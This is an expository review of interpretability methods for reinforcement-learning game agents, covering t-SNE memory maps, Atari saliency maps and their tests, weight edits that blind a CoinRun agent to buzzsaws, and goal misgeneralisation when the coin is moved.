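A person has to decide what each cluster in an Atari map means. Schlegel and colleagues used Ring World, a task small enough for them to know beforehand what the clusters should mean. The agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring of ten cells. It observes a 1 in one cell and a 0 in the other nine, so it has to remember how far it has moved since it last saw the 1.

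The agent earns no reward. It moves at random and learns 20 predictions about what would happen if it kept going in one direction. There are ten predictions for each direction, each with a different discount factor γ from 0 to 0.9. If the marked cell is d steps away in that direction, the correct prediction is γ^(d−1). With γ = 0.9 and the marked cell four steps away, it is 0.729. All 20 correct predictions depend only on the agent's position, so a good memory should have ten clusters, one for each cell.

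Schlegel and colleagues compared the additive and multiplicative designs from the previous section. If xₜ is the current observation together with the old memory, and aₜ₋₁ is the last action, the new memory is

$$s_t = \tanh(W x_t + W^a a_{t-1} + b) \quad \text{(additive)}$$

$$s_t = \tanh(W_{a_{t-1}} x_t) \quad \text{(multiplicative)}$$

In the additive design, the action only shifts the result by a fixed amount. The same matrix W updates the memory whichever way the agent moved, although clockwise and anticlockwise steps should change the remembered position in opposite ways. The multiplicative design has a separate matrix for each direction. To keep the number of weights about equal, Schlegel and colleagues gave the additive network 15 memory units and the multiplicative one 12.

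They trained each design for 300,000 steps in 50 runs. The multiplicative design had the lowest error, and it learned the task even when training traced errors back through only six steps, fewer than it takes to go round the ring. Most of its runs came close to zero error, and a few bad starts accounted for most of its remaining average error. The additive network made visible mistakes in both short- and long-horizon predictions.

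To find out why, Schlegel and colleagues recorded the memory of trained networks for another 1,000 steps and drew t-SNE maps with a perplexity of 30. They coloured each map once by the agent's true position and once by its last action. With the random seed on which the additive design had done best, the additive network separated the positions to some extent, but it also split its memory strongly by the last action. The multiplicative network grouped its memory by position, with only a small split by action in a few cells. In the median run of each design, the multiplicative map looked much the same, but the additive network no longer separated the positions at all.

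This suggests that the gap in error arises because the additive network records what the agent just did but keeps a poor record of where it is. Schlegel and colleagues had guessed that the multiplicative design was better at separating histories by their actions. They write that the maps match this guess, but they also report that both designs separated the last action equally well. The maps are more consistent with the multiplicative design being better at working out the agent's position from its actions.

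The multiplicative network's map also adds little evidence beyond its low error. Each position has a different set of correct predictions, so a network with almost no error must have different memories for different positions, and its map could be expected to separate the ten cells. The additive network's strong split by action is more informative because the error alone wouldn't reveal it, but it comes from maps of two runs out of 50. A probe trained to read the position from all 50 networks would be a better check and would avoid the distortions of t-SNE.

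### Trying to repair the method

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) object that the earlier Atari maps are unstable and that people have to label them by hand. They also note that Atari games have fixed scenery, so states with the same meaning tend to have similar pixels, and a cluster could reflect either the meaning or the pixels. They therefore used Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels and backgrounds for each episode.

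They demonstrated t-SNE's instability with an agent trained on the Procgen game CoinRun. Removing half of about 25,000 states or changing the random seed drastically changed the map. t-SNE also split what they considered single groups into many small clusters.

Their replacement is a small network that learns to place the agent's hidden activations on a flat map while the agent itself is training. Like t-SNE, it compares similarities between pairs of points before and after the reduction, but it uses the same type of curve for both, which should distort the gaps less:

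$$d(m,n) = \left(1 + \frac{\lVert z_m - z_n \rVert^2}{\alpha}\right)^{-\frac{\alpha+1}{2}}, \qquad \alpha = 20$$

where z is a point's position either among the original activations or on the map. A second component learns eight cluster centres and assigns each state to the nearest one. After training, the map is a fixed function, so a given state always lands in the same place. This removes the instability for one trained agent, though training again could still produce a different map.

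The repair changes the agent being studied. Training now rewards compact clusters, and the policy receives the cluster number as an extra input. The scores stayed close to those of ordinary PPO, but the representation may have changed. Zhang and colleagues' t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent on CoinRun had no clear clusters. Their results are therefore weak evidence for their broader claim that reinforcement learning produces such clusters on its own.

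To test whether the clusters have a meaning, they asked 15 people to watch clips sorted by cluster. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average agreement that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, and matched a written description of it, was between 4.1 and 4.4. The raters had no randomly sorted clips for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also compared trained and untrained networks over 50,000 states:

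| Game | Pixel distance within clusters, untrained | Pixel distance within clusters, trained | Chance of changing cluster, untrained | Chance of changing cluster, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 77.1 | 100.0 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Jumper | 104.6 | 110.3 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Ninja | 87.6 | 141.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

After training, states in the same cluster looked less alike, so the clusters don't merely reflect similar pixels. That alone doesn't show that the clusters are meaningful, because sorting the states at random would also group dissimilar screens. In FruitBot and Jumper, the agent also stayed in the same cluster for longer after training, which random sorting wouldn't produce. The agent didn't stay longer in Ninja, and the difference in Jumper's pixel distances is small.

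Two smaller observations are more convincing, because they could have contradicted the labels. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using a radar display. One cluster seemed to be for touching a carrot below the agent. Zhang and colleagues suspected that it depended on the radar instead, so they erased the carrot from one of the cluster's screens, and the state stayed in the same cluster. In Ninja, the agent has to reach a mushroom at the far right of the level. The cluster that seemed to be for approaching the mushroom turned out to depend on the wall at the right-hand edge. In one episode, the wall was in view but the mushroom wasn't, and the agent walked back and forth on the ledge for a long time. In both games, the obvious name for the cluster was wrong, though people who watched the clips would probably have agreed with it.

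## Saliency maps of Atari agents and the experiments that tested them

Zhang and colleagues erased a carrot from one Jumper screen to test whether a cluster depended on it. Perturbation saliency repeats this kind of test across the whole screen. A program alters one small patch at a time, measures how much the network's output changes, and marks the patches that changed it most. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues developed a version for game-playing agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). Later researchers have both used and criticised their method.

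### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues trained actor-critic agents with an algorithm called A3C. Each agent has a recurrent network and receives one grey frame of 80 × 80 pixels at a time. To test the patch around pixel (i, j), they first make a blurred copy A(Iₜ) of the current frame Iₜ. They then mix the copy with the original:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

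The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a mask with values between 0 and 1, highest at the chosen pixel and fading out over several pixels. This produces the original frame with one soft-edged blurry spot. If the ball in Pong is under the spot, the frame no longer shows exactly where it is. Earlier methods covered the patch with a grey square, but the square's edges add new information that might affect a network's output.

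They run the network on the altered frame, leaving its memory of earlier frames as it was, and compare the outputs:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames so far, I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the last frame altered, and π_u is the actor's logits, the raw scores that the network turns into action probabilities. A second map uses the critic's value estimate instead of the logits. The program repeats the test at every fifth pixel in each direction, for a total of 256 tests per frame, and enlarges the resulting grid to cover the screen.

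Suppose an agent has three actions with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and blurring a patch changes them to 1, 2 and 0. The saliency is ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1, and the agent now prefers the second action. If the blur had raised all three logits by 1, the saliency would have been 1.5, but the action probabilities would not have changed, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A patch can therefore be bright without affecting what the agent does. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. The formula also discards the direction of the change, so the map doesn't show which action a patch favours.

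### What the maps suggested

For their three strongest agents, Greydanus and colleagues watched saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and noted what stood out. The Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. Before seeing the maps, they had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the map was bright around the agent's paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and was carrying out a precise sequence of moves against it, but they didn't test this by changing the opponent. Another possible explanation is that the agent's memory already contained information about the ball's path, so blurring the ball in the latest frame had little effect.

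In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, which suggested that the agent was aiming rather than spraying shots at dense groups. In Breakout, the far left of the wall lit up suddenly in the critic's map and stayed bright for about 70 frames. The researchers had expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game.

They also saved copies of the agents during training. Maps of the early copies were diffuse. Half-trained Space Invaders agents were sensitive mainly to the shield in front of their ship and seemed to fire upwards without aiming, while later ones picked out targets. In Breakout, the actor's map came to centre on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. Beylier and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the maps of PPO agents became more like human gaze during training, though an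 agent and a person can be sensitive to the same places for different reasons.

Three other agents never reached human level. In MsPacman, the maps highlighted the corridors that the player had cleared of dots, but they did not highlight the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The agent would therefore have to learn to avoid ghosts from the rewards it missed after being caught, which is harder than learning from a penalty.

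### Planted hints and a survey

Greydanus and colleagues tested saliency maps in a case where they knew which pixels should matter. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the action a strong expert agent would most probably take. They trained some agents to imitate the expert with these hints, and control agents with random values in the same pixels. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games they tried, because the hint pixels were salient only for the agents that could use them.

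This is good evidence that the method can find a decisive cue and ignore a useless one. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the method's inventors verified a map only in this case, where they had added the cue themselves. The inventors did not run such a check on the strategies they described in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout.

They then asked 31 students to watch a hint-trained agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and to say which agent had the more robust strategy:

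| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with real hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 67.7% also named the hint pixels as the main thing the first agent relied on. The sample is small, and everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the agents twice. The cue was also easy to find, so the survey doesn't show that maps would help people with an agent whose weakness is less obvious.

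### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 of the 90 papers they examined. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further evidence. For one of these, researchers placed an extra pellet beside a path that a Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent went past without collecting it, as they had expected if it had memorised its route.

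Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, none of which were tested. Zahavy and colleagues made another, that their Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show that a network had not "misunderstood" something. They recommend stating each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

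They also wanted a better way to test such claims than altering pixels, because a blur produces an image that would never appear in the game and leaves the game itself unchanged. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object and then draws the matching screen. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and Amidar and compared three kinds of saliency map: the blurring method; object saliency, which masks whole objects; and Jacobian saliency, which measures the response to tiny changes in individual pixels.

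Their Amidar score experiment illustrates the full procedure. In Amidar, the player has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps were bright on the player, as expected, but often just as bright on the displayed score. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same moves always has the same score at the same point on its route. Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent had learned to use the score to decide where to go next.

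They reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. They ran 50 samples of each change for 1,000 steps, recording the agent's reward and the average saliency in a box around the score. Every change affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early, and the agent did worse when the score jumped about than when it was frozen or counted down. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual level. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was weak in all four cases, between 0.04 and 0.27. They call all but one of these correlations insignificant, although their table gives very small p-values for three of the four.

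The saliency map correctly highlighted the score as important, since changing the score changed how the agent played. But the map's brightness gave almost no indication of which changes would make the agent play worse. The experiment also does not show how the agent uses the score. The early deaths could occur because the agent uses the score to follow a memorised route, or because the network responds badly to scores it has never seen at that point in the game.

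In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues tested the popular idea that agents aim at tunnels. If they do, the bright spot on a tunnel should move with the tunnel. But when the bricks were shifted sideways, the saliency weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, which preserves their relative positions. The network's response therefore depends on the tunnel's position on the screen. This rules out a general concept of tunnels, but an agent that always digs on the same side might well have learned to aim at that one tunnel. The experiment measured saliency and didn't count how often the agent hit the ball towards a tunnel that had moved.

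Their last hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid nearby ones. Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, object saliency had no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to it. The result for the blurring method is less clear than they suggest. In recorded play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when closer, with correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3, but when the researchers moved the enemies, only one still had a detectable effect, and it was weaker.

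Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence. They show that interpretations like those of Greydanus and colleagues can be wrong. But they used one algorithm with default settings on two games, so they haven't refuted what Greydanus and colleagues wrote about their own agents, which were recurrent.

### Where a network is sensitive and why it acts

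A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive, but explaining why the agent acts as it does also requires the rule that connects what is in those places to the action. Many rules can produce the same map. For example, one Pong agent might move to the height of the ball and use the position of the opponent's paddle only to choose the angle of its shot, while another might move to the height of the opponent's paddle. Both would be sensitive to that paddle.

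Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a real case of this. The opponent in Pong is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle's position indicates the ball's height. Maps of their PPO agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible way of playing. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent failed even to catch the ball, which doesn't require seeing the opponent.

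Hiding the opponent also makes the screen unfamiliar, which might hurt a network's play for other reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that avoids this by overwriting the game's memory, so that the opponent stays visible but doesn't move while the ball is heading towards the agent. Agents do worse in this variant too, although the ball behaves as before. Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that choose actions from named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. When they removed the opponent's position from the distances such an agent could use, the failure went away. Together these results strongly support the shortcut explanation, but the two papers share an author and a set of modified games, so they aren't independent replications.

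Blüml and colleagues applied the same approach to other games. They compared people and agents on 15 variants, most meant to be easier than the original, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars have stopped. People did better on 13 of these. Even IMPALA, the agent that coped best in their wider tests, lost more than half its performance on 10. These drops show that the agents depend on something that changed, but identifying it takes a separate experiment for each game, as it did in Pong.

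Defenders of saliency maps can argue, with some justification, that a map only has to produce ideas worth testing. The researchers found a real feature of the reward by following up on the MsPacman maps, and computing a map takes little computation. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), relevance maps of a pinball agent shifted from a row of icons to a pipe once the icons had changed for the fourth time. This suggests that the agent used the icons to track its progress, which researchers could test by altering the icons.

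But a map can also discourage a needed test. Someone who saw the ball and both paddles highlighted in Pong would have had little reason to suspect a shortcut, and Delfosse and colleagues credit its discovery to their more transparent agents, not to the maps. It is also unclear how often hypotheses drawn from maps are right. Atrey and colleagues found problems with all three they tested, but they had picked unusual or popular ones, so their results are weak evidence of the general rate. Maps are a reasonable source of hypotheses as long as an unsurprising map isn't taken as reassurance.

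### Learned masks and known answers

In 2025, Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, replaced the fixed blur with a second network, VisionMask, which learns to draw the maps. For each possible action i, it outputs a mask mᵢ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask keeps some of the screen s and replaces the rest with background r:

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

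The agent stays frozen while VisionMask trains. Training rewards masks that make the agent choose the intended action and no other. It also requires that the masks be small and that the rest of the screen not lead the agent to prefer any action. The resulting map is more specific than a blur-based map because it contrasts the chosen action with the alternatives.

Zuo and colleagues measured how often the agent chose the same action when it could see only the highlighted part. They compared VisionMask with several methods, including Explainer, an earlier learned mask for image classifiers:

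| Environment | Greydanus and colleagues | Explainer | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9% | 92.2% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | 27.4% | 90.2% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| MsPacman | 46.1% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom | 75.2% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| Highway driving | 92.7% | 95.0% | 98.1% |

The learned masks have an advantage in this test because they are trained for almost exactly what it measures, while blur maps were not designed to be used as masks. In another test, Zuo and colleagues deleted pixels from most to least salient and measured how fast the probability of the chosen action fell. VisionMask again beat the blurring method in all six environments, by a wide margin in MsPacman and a narrow one in Enduro.

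These experiments test the causal effect of the pixels, since they change the input and measure the agent's response. But a picture with most of the screen missing is even less like the game than a blurred one, and a mask trained to produce an action may succeed partly because of how the network reacts to odd images. Zuo and colleagues come closer to testing an explanation in three examples where they removed a whole object. Without a carnivorous plant, the Mario agent jumped right instead of moving left. Without the car in front, the Enduro agent accelerated, and without a shark behind it, the Seaquest agent stopped firing. Each test could have come out differently, but these are only three chosen frames. The researchers also edited only the picture, not the game, so they didn't follow what the agent would have done next.

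They also showed nine maps to 63 people, and over 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent. Unlike the question in the hint-pixel survey, this one had no right answer, so the responses measure how convincing the maps are, and the misleading Pong maps might have scored well too.

Other recent work doesn't test its maps. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares maps of five agents in the game CoinRun and attributes more structured attention to curiosity-driven training. The evidence for that claim is weak because the paper is a student project by one person, covers one game, and includes no interventions.

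Maier and colleagues want to test explanation methods on a system whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console as two programs that exactly match a standard emulator's memory and pixels on all 64 supported games. Gradient-based methods need smooth functions, but a console's logic uses discrete values, so the programs compute each frame exactly and take gradients from a smoothed version of the same steps. A researcher can use them to find which byte of memory or joystick input a pixel depends on, and check the answer against the console's known design. Maier and colleagues have only demonstrated this by example, on the path from joystick to screen. They haven't yet used the programs to compare saliency methods, and a method that worked on the console could still fail on a trained agent, whose rules nobody wrote down.

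## A CoinRun agent whose objects could be named and removed

In 2020, Hilton and colleagues tried to find out which objects an agent trained on the video game CoinRun had learned to detect, which a saliency map doesn't show. They found parts of the agent's network that responded to particular objects, such as coins and buzzsaws, and edited the weights to make the agent partly blind to one kind of object at a time. A year later, other researchers found that CoinRun agents ran past the coin when the researchers moved it.

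### The game and the agent

Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a platform game, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level. The player starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends when the player collects the coin, takes 1,000 steps, or touches an obstacle such as an enemy or a buzzsaw.

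Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The agent has no memory and chooses each action based on a single 64 × 64 pixel image. Two small squares in the corner of the image show the player's speed. Five convolutional layers, which detect the same patterns at every position in the image, feed into further layers that output both the action probabilities and the value estimate, so the actor and the critic share most of the network. Because the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

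### From channels to objects

Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the third convolutional layer. Its output is a grid with 32 numbers, called channels, at each position. They used attribution, which divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs or, as here, among the activations of a hidden layer. Let a be the layer's activations and F(a) the value estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. A simple kind of attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F, the rate at which F changes with that activation:

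$$\nabla F(a) \odot a$$

This can be badly wrong when the gradient isn't constant. Suppose there is only one activation, a = 3, and F(a) = 1 − e^(−a). The value estimate is 0.95, and it would drop to 0 without the activation. But the curve is nearly flat at a = 3, with a gradient of 0.05, so the simple method gives the activation a credit of only 0.15. Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over every strength of activation between zero and the actual one:

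$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha\right) \odot a$$

In the example, this gives the full 0.95. With many activations, the credits add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate the network would give if the whole layer were zero. Unlike blur-based saliency, these credits have a sign, and a positive credit means the activation raised the estimate.

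Reading 32 channels at every position would be impractical, so Hilton and colleagues reduced them with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They put the attributions from a few thousand frames into a table M, with one column for each channel and one row for each position in each frame. NMF looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to M:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of H is a mixture of channels, and W gives the amount of each mixture at each position. Suppose there are three channels and M has the rows (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) and (3, 0, 0). The mixtures (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 0) are enough to rebuild M exactly. The first two rows of M are one and two times the first mixture, and the last row is three times the second. Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

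The researchers named each mixture, or "feature", by looking at the image patches where it was strongest. When they reduced the layer to four features, one responded to buzzsaws, one to coins and one to enemies moving left. The fourth responded to anything moving right, whether an enemy or the player. Each feature consisted mostly of a single channel. The names are the researchers' judgements, based on a limited number of patches. They also tried to generate an image that would activate each feature most strongly. This method works well for image classifiers, but here it produced only clouds of colour.

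### Failures and mistaken objects

The agent failed about 1 in 200 levels, and Hilton and colleagues went through some of these failures step by step. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent moved too far to the right and couldn't avoid the buzzsaw when it came back into view. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on dropped below the edge of the screen, and the agent fell short of it. An agent with a memory might have kept track of the hidden object in both cases. In a third, the agent pressed "down", apparently to delay a jump, and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Unlucky draws from the action probabilities also contributed to some failures. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

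Hilton and colleagues also searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the critic had estimated. At one of these, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature. At another, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single frame because the buzzsaw feature had responded to the player's character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but it had a smaller effect.

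Neither error changed what the agent did, so neither could have affected its learning curve. The explanations are plausible, but they depend on the attributions. Repainting the yellow-brown shape and checking whether the jump disappeared would have tested them directly.

### Editing the weights

Hilton and colleagues did test two of their features directly. If v is the mixture of channels that makes up a feature, the matrix

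$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes v from a set of activations and leaves every direction at right angles to it unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that nothing along v could pass through. When a feature is almost a single channel, this is nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

They made one agent blind to the buzzsaw feature and another blind to the feature for left-moving enemies. They also ran the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. They tested each case on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit:

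| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left the other kinds of failure almost unchanged. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies had a similarly specific effect, although deaths from right-moving enemies also rose. Enemies can turn around, so an agent that fails to detect one moving left may still collide with it when it is moving right.

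An edit that merely damaged the network would have increased every kind of failure, so the result supports the names given to the features. This test could easily have shown the names to be wrong, and most of the saliency claims in the previous section did not pass a comparable one. The result also shows that the features affect the actor, although Hilton and colleagues found them through the critic's value estimates.

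The edit removed only part of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. The original agent hit a buzzsaw in 0.37% of levels, the edited agent in 12.76%, and an agent that couldn't see buzzsaws at all in 32.20%. The edit therefore produced about 39% of the increase that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the procedure but couldn't get much beyond 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. "Buzzsaw detector" is a fair name for the feature, but the network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that their method hadn't found.

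### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found features in the other layers much harder to name. The third layer represents objects and their positions, which CoinRun randomises from level to level, but the game draws its graphics from a small fixed set and its rules never change. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data are varied enough at that level. An agent can memorise a few levels, but to play many it has to recognise buzzsaws wherever they appear. They make an exception for variety that is irrelevant to the task, because a network doesn't need to form features for it.

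To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features from each agent. They checked whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows averages over the two agents and, for the features, over both researchers:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
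|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8%, 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3%, 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0%, 21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8%, 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8%, 90.0% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0%, 90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0%, 96.3% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so their training curves would hardly distinguish them. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, and its features corresponded to irrelevant background objects. The agent had probably memorised how many steps were left in each level.

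Hilton and colleagues acknowledge flaws in this experiment. They hid the number of training levels from the raters, but the raters could partly guess it from how smooth the value graphs were. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which makes a trend more likely to appear. The ratings were subjective too. For an agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

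The rise from below 21% to above 80% is probably too large for these flaws to explain entirely. Its cause is less clear, because agents trained on more levels also coped better with new ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of competence. Another result fits the hypothesis less well. They retrained the agent with randomly generated graphics, hoping that more visual variety would produce clearer images of its features, and saw no noticeable improvement. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

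Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis directly since. A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, used a similar five-layer network for the game Heist, but it deliberately analysed a single model in one environment. Pandev trained agents on only ten CoinRun levels, which under the hypothesis should make their features hard to interpret, but described one agent's maps as centring on platform edges and collectable objects. Nobody tested these maps, so they are very weak evidence against the hypothesis.

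### Moving the coin

CoinRun's layouts vary, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that simply goes right. To tell these apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

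This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. To define the difference, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The probability p_agt(τ) assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward and averages over the possible rewards. The probability p_dev(τ) assumes that the agent is a "device", which follows fixed rules without pursuing anything. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little reward and, on average,

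$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They tried this definition on artificial paths in a small grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability that paths to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and a 0.0674 probability for random paths. The calculation is impractical for large games, so for CoinRun they relied on the agents' behaviour.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them, but that score alone would be misleading, because a simple program that chose at random between moving right and moving diagonally right collected it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding obstacles. They also saw the agent jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind the agent. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but the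 result for the ordinary agent doesn't depend on it.

The coin may still have had a slight influence. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents ran past it much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere.

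Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games, including one in a maze agent that the next section covers. In one game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 cases. In another, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use.

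### What the value function showed

A PPO agent's critic doesn't choose actions, so it might have assigned value to the coin even though the actor ignored it. To find out, Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no detectable difference at any stage. On maps of the critic's sensitivity to individual pixels, the end wall was at least as prominent as the coin.

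The critic might therefore assign high value to the wall, or to being far to the right. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin would normally be. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so someone who read only the critic's estimates would have wrongly expected the agent to stay at the wall.

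Langosco and colleagues reported in an earlier account of their work that they had also run Hilton and colleagues' published agent on levels with moved coins. It ignored the coin too, even though its network had a feature for coins. They applied the attribution and factorisation method to these levels. The coin generally no longer had a positive effect on the value estimate, and several features responded to both coins and other things, such as buzzsaws. They found no feature that detected coins regardless of context, though they called the results somewhat inconclusive.

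Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he criticised this follow-up. His agent had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the modified levels came from a later version without the squares that indicate speed, so they differed from its training levels in more than the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues had also used the modified levels to choose the features as well as to measure their effects. If the old coin feature had become weaker without disappearing, the factorisation might have left it out. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their effects on the modified ones. Even if the coin feature had less effect there, the cause could be that it responded less to coins or that later layers used it less.

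He also warned against naming features by their strongest examples. Coins can appear in most of a feature's strongest examples even if the feature responds only slightly to coins. In his own paper, one feature was often active on platforms without buzzsaws, even though every example patch contained a buzzsaw. Langosco and colleagues ran the tests with 950 images and a permeable wall on their own agents. Those tests avoid these problems because they don't depend on named features.

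### Could the 2020 analysis have predicted this?

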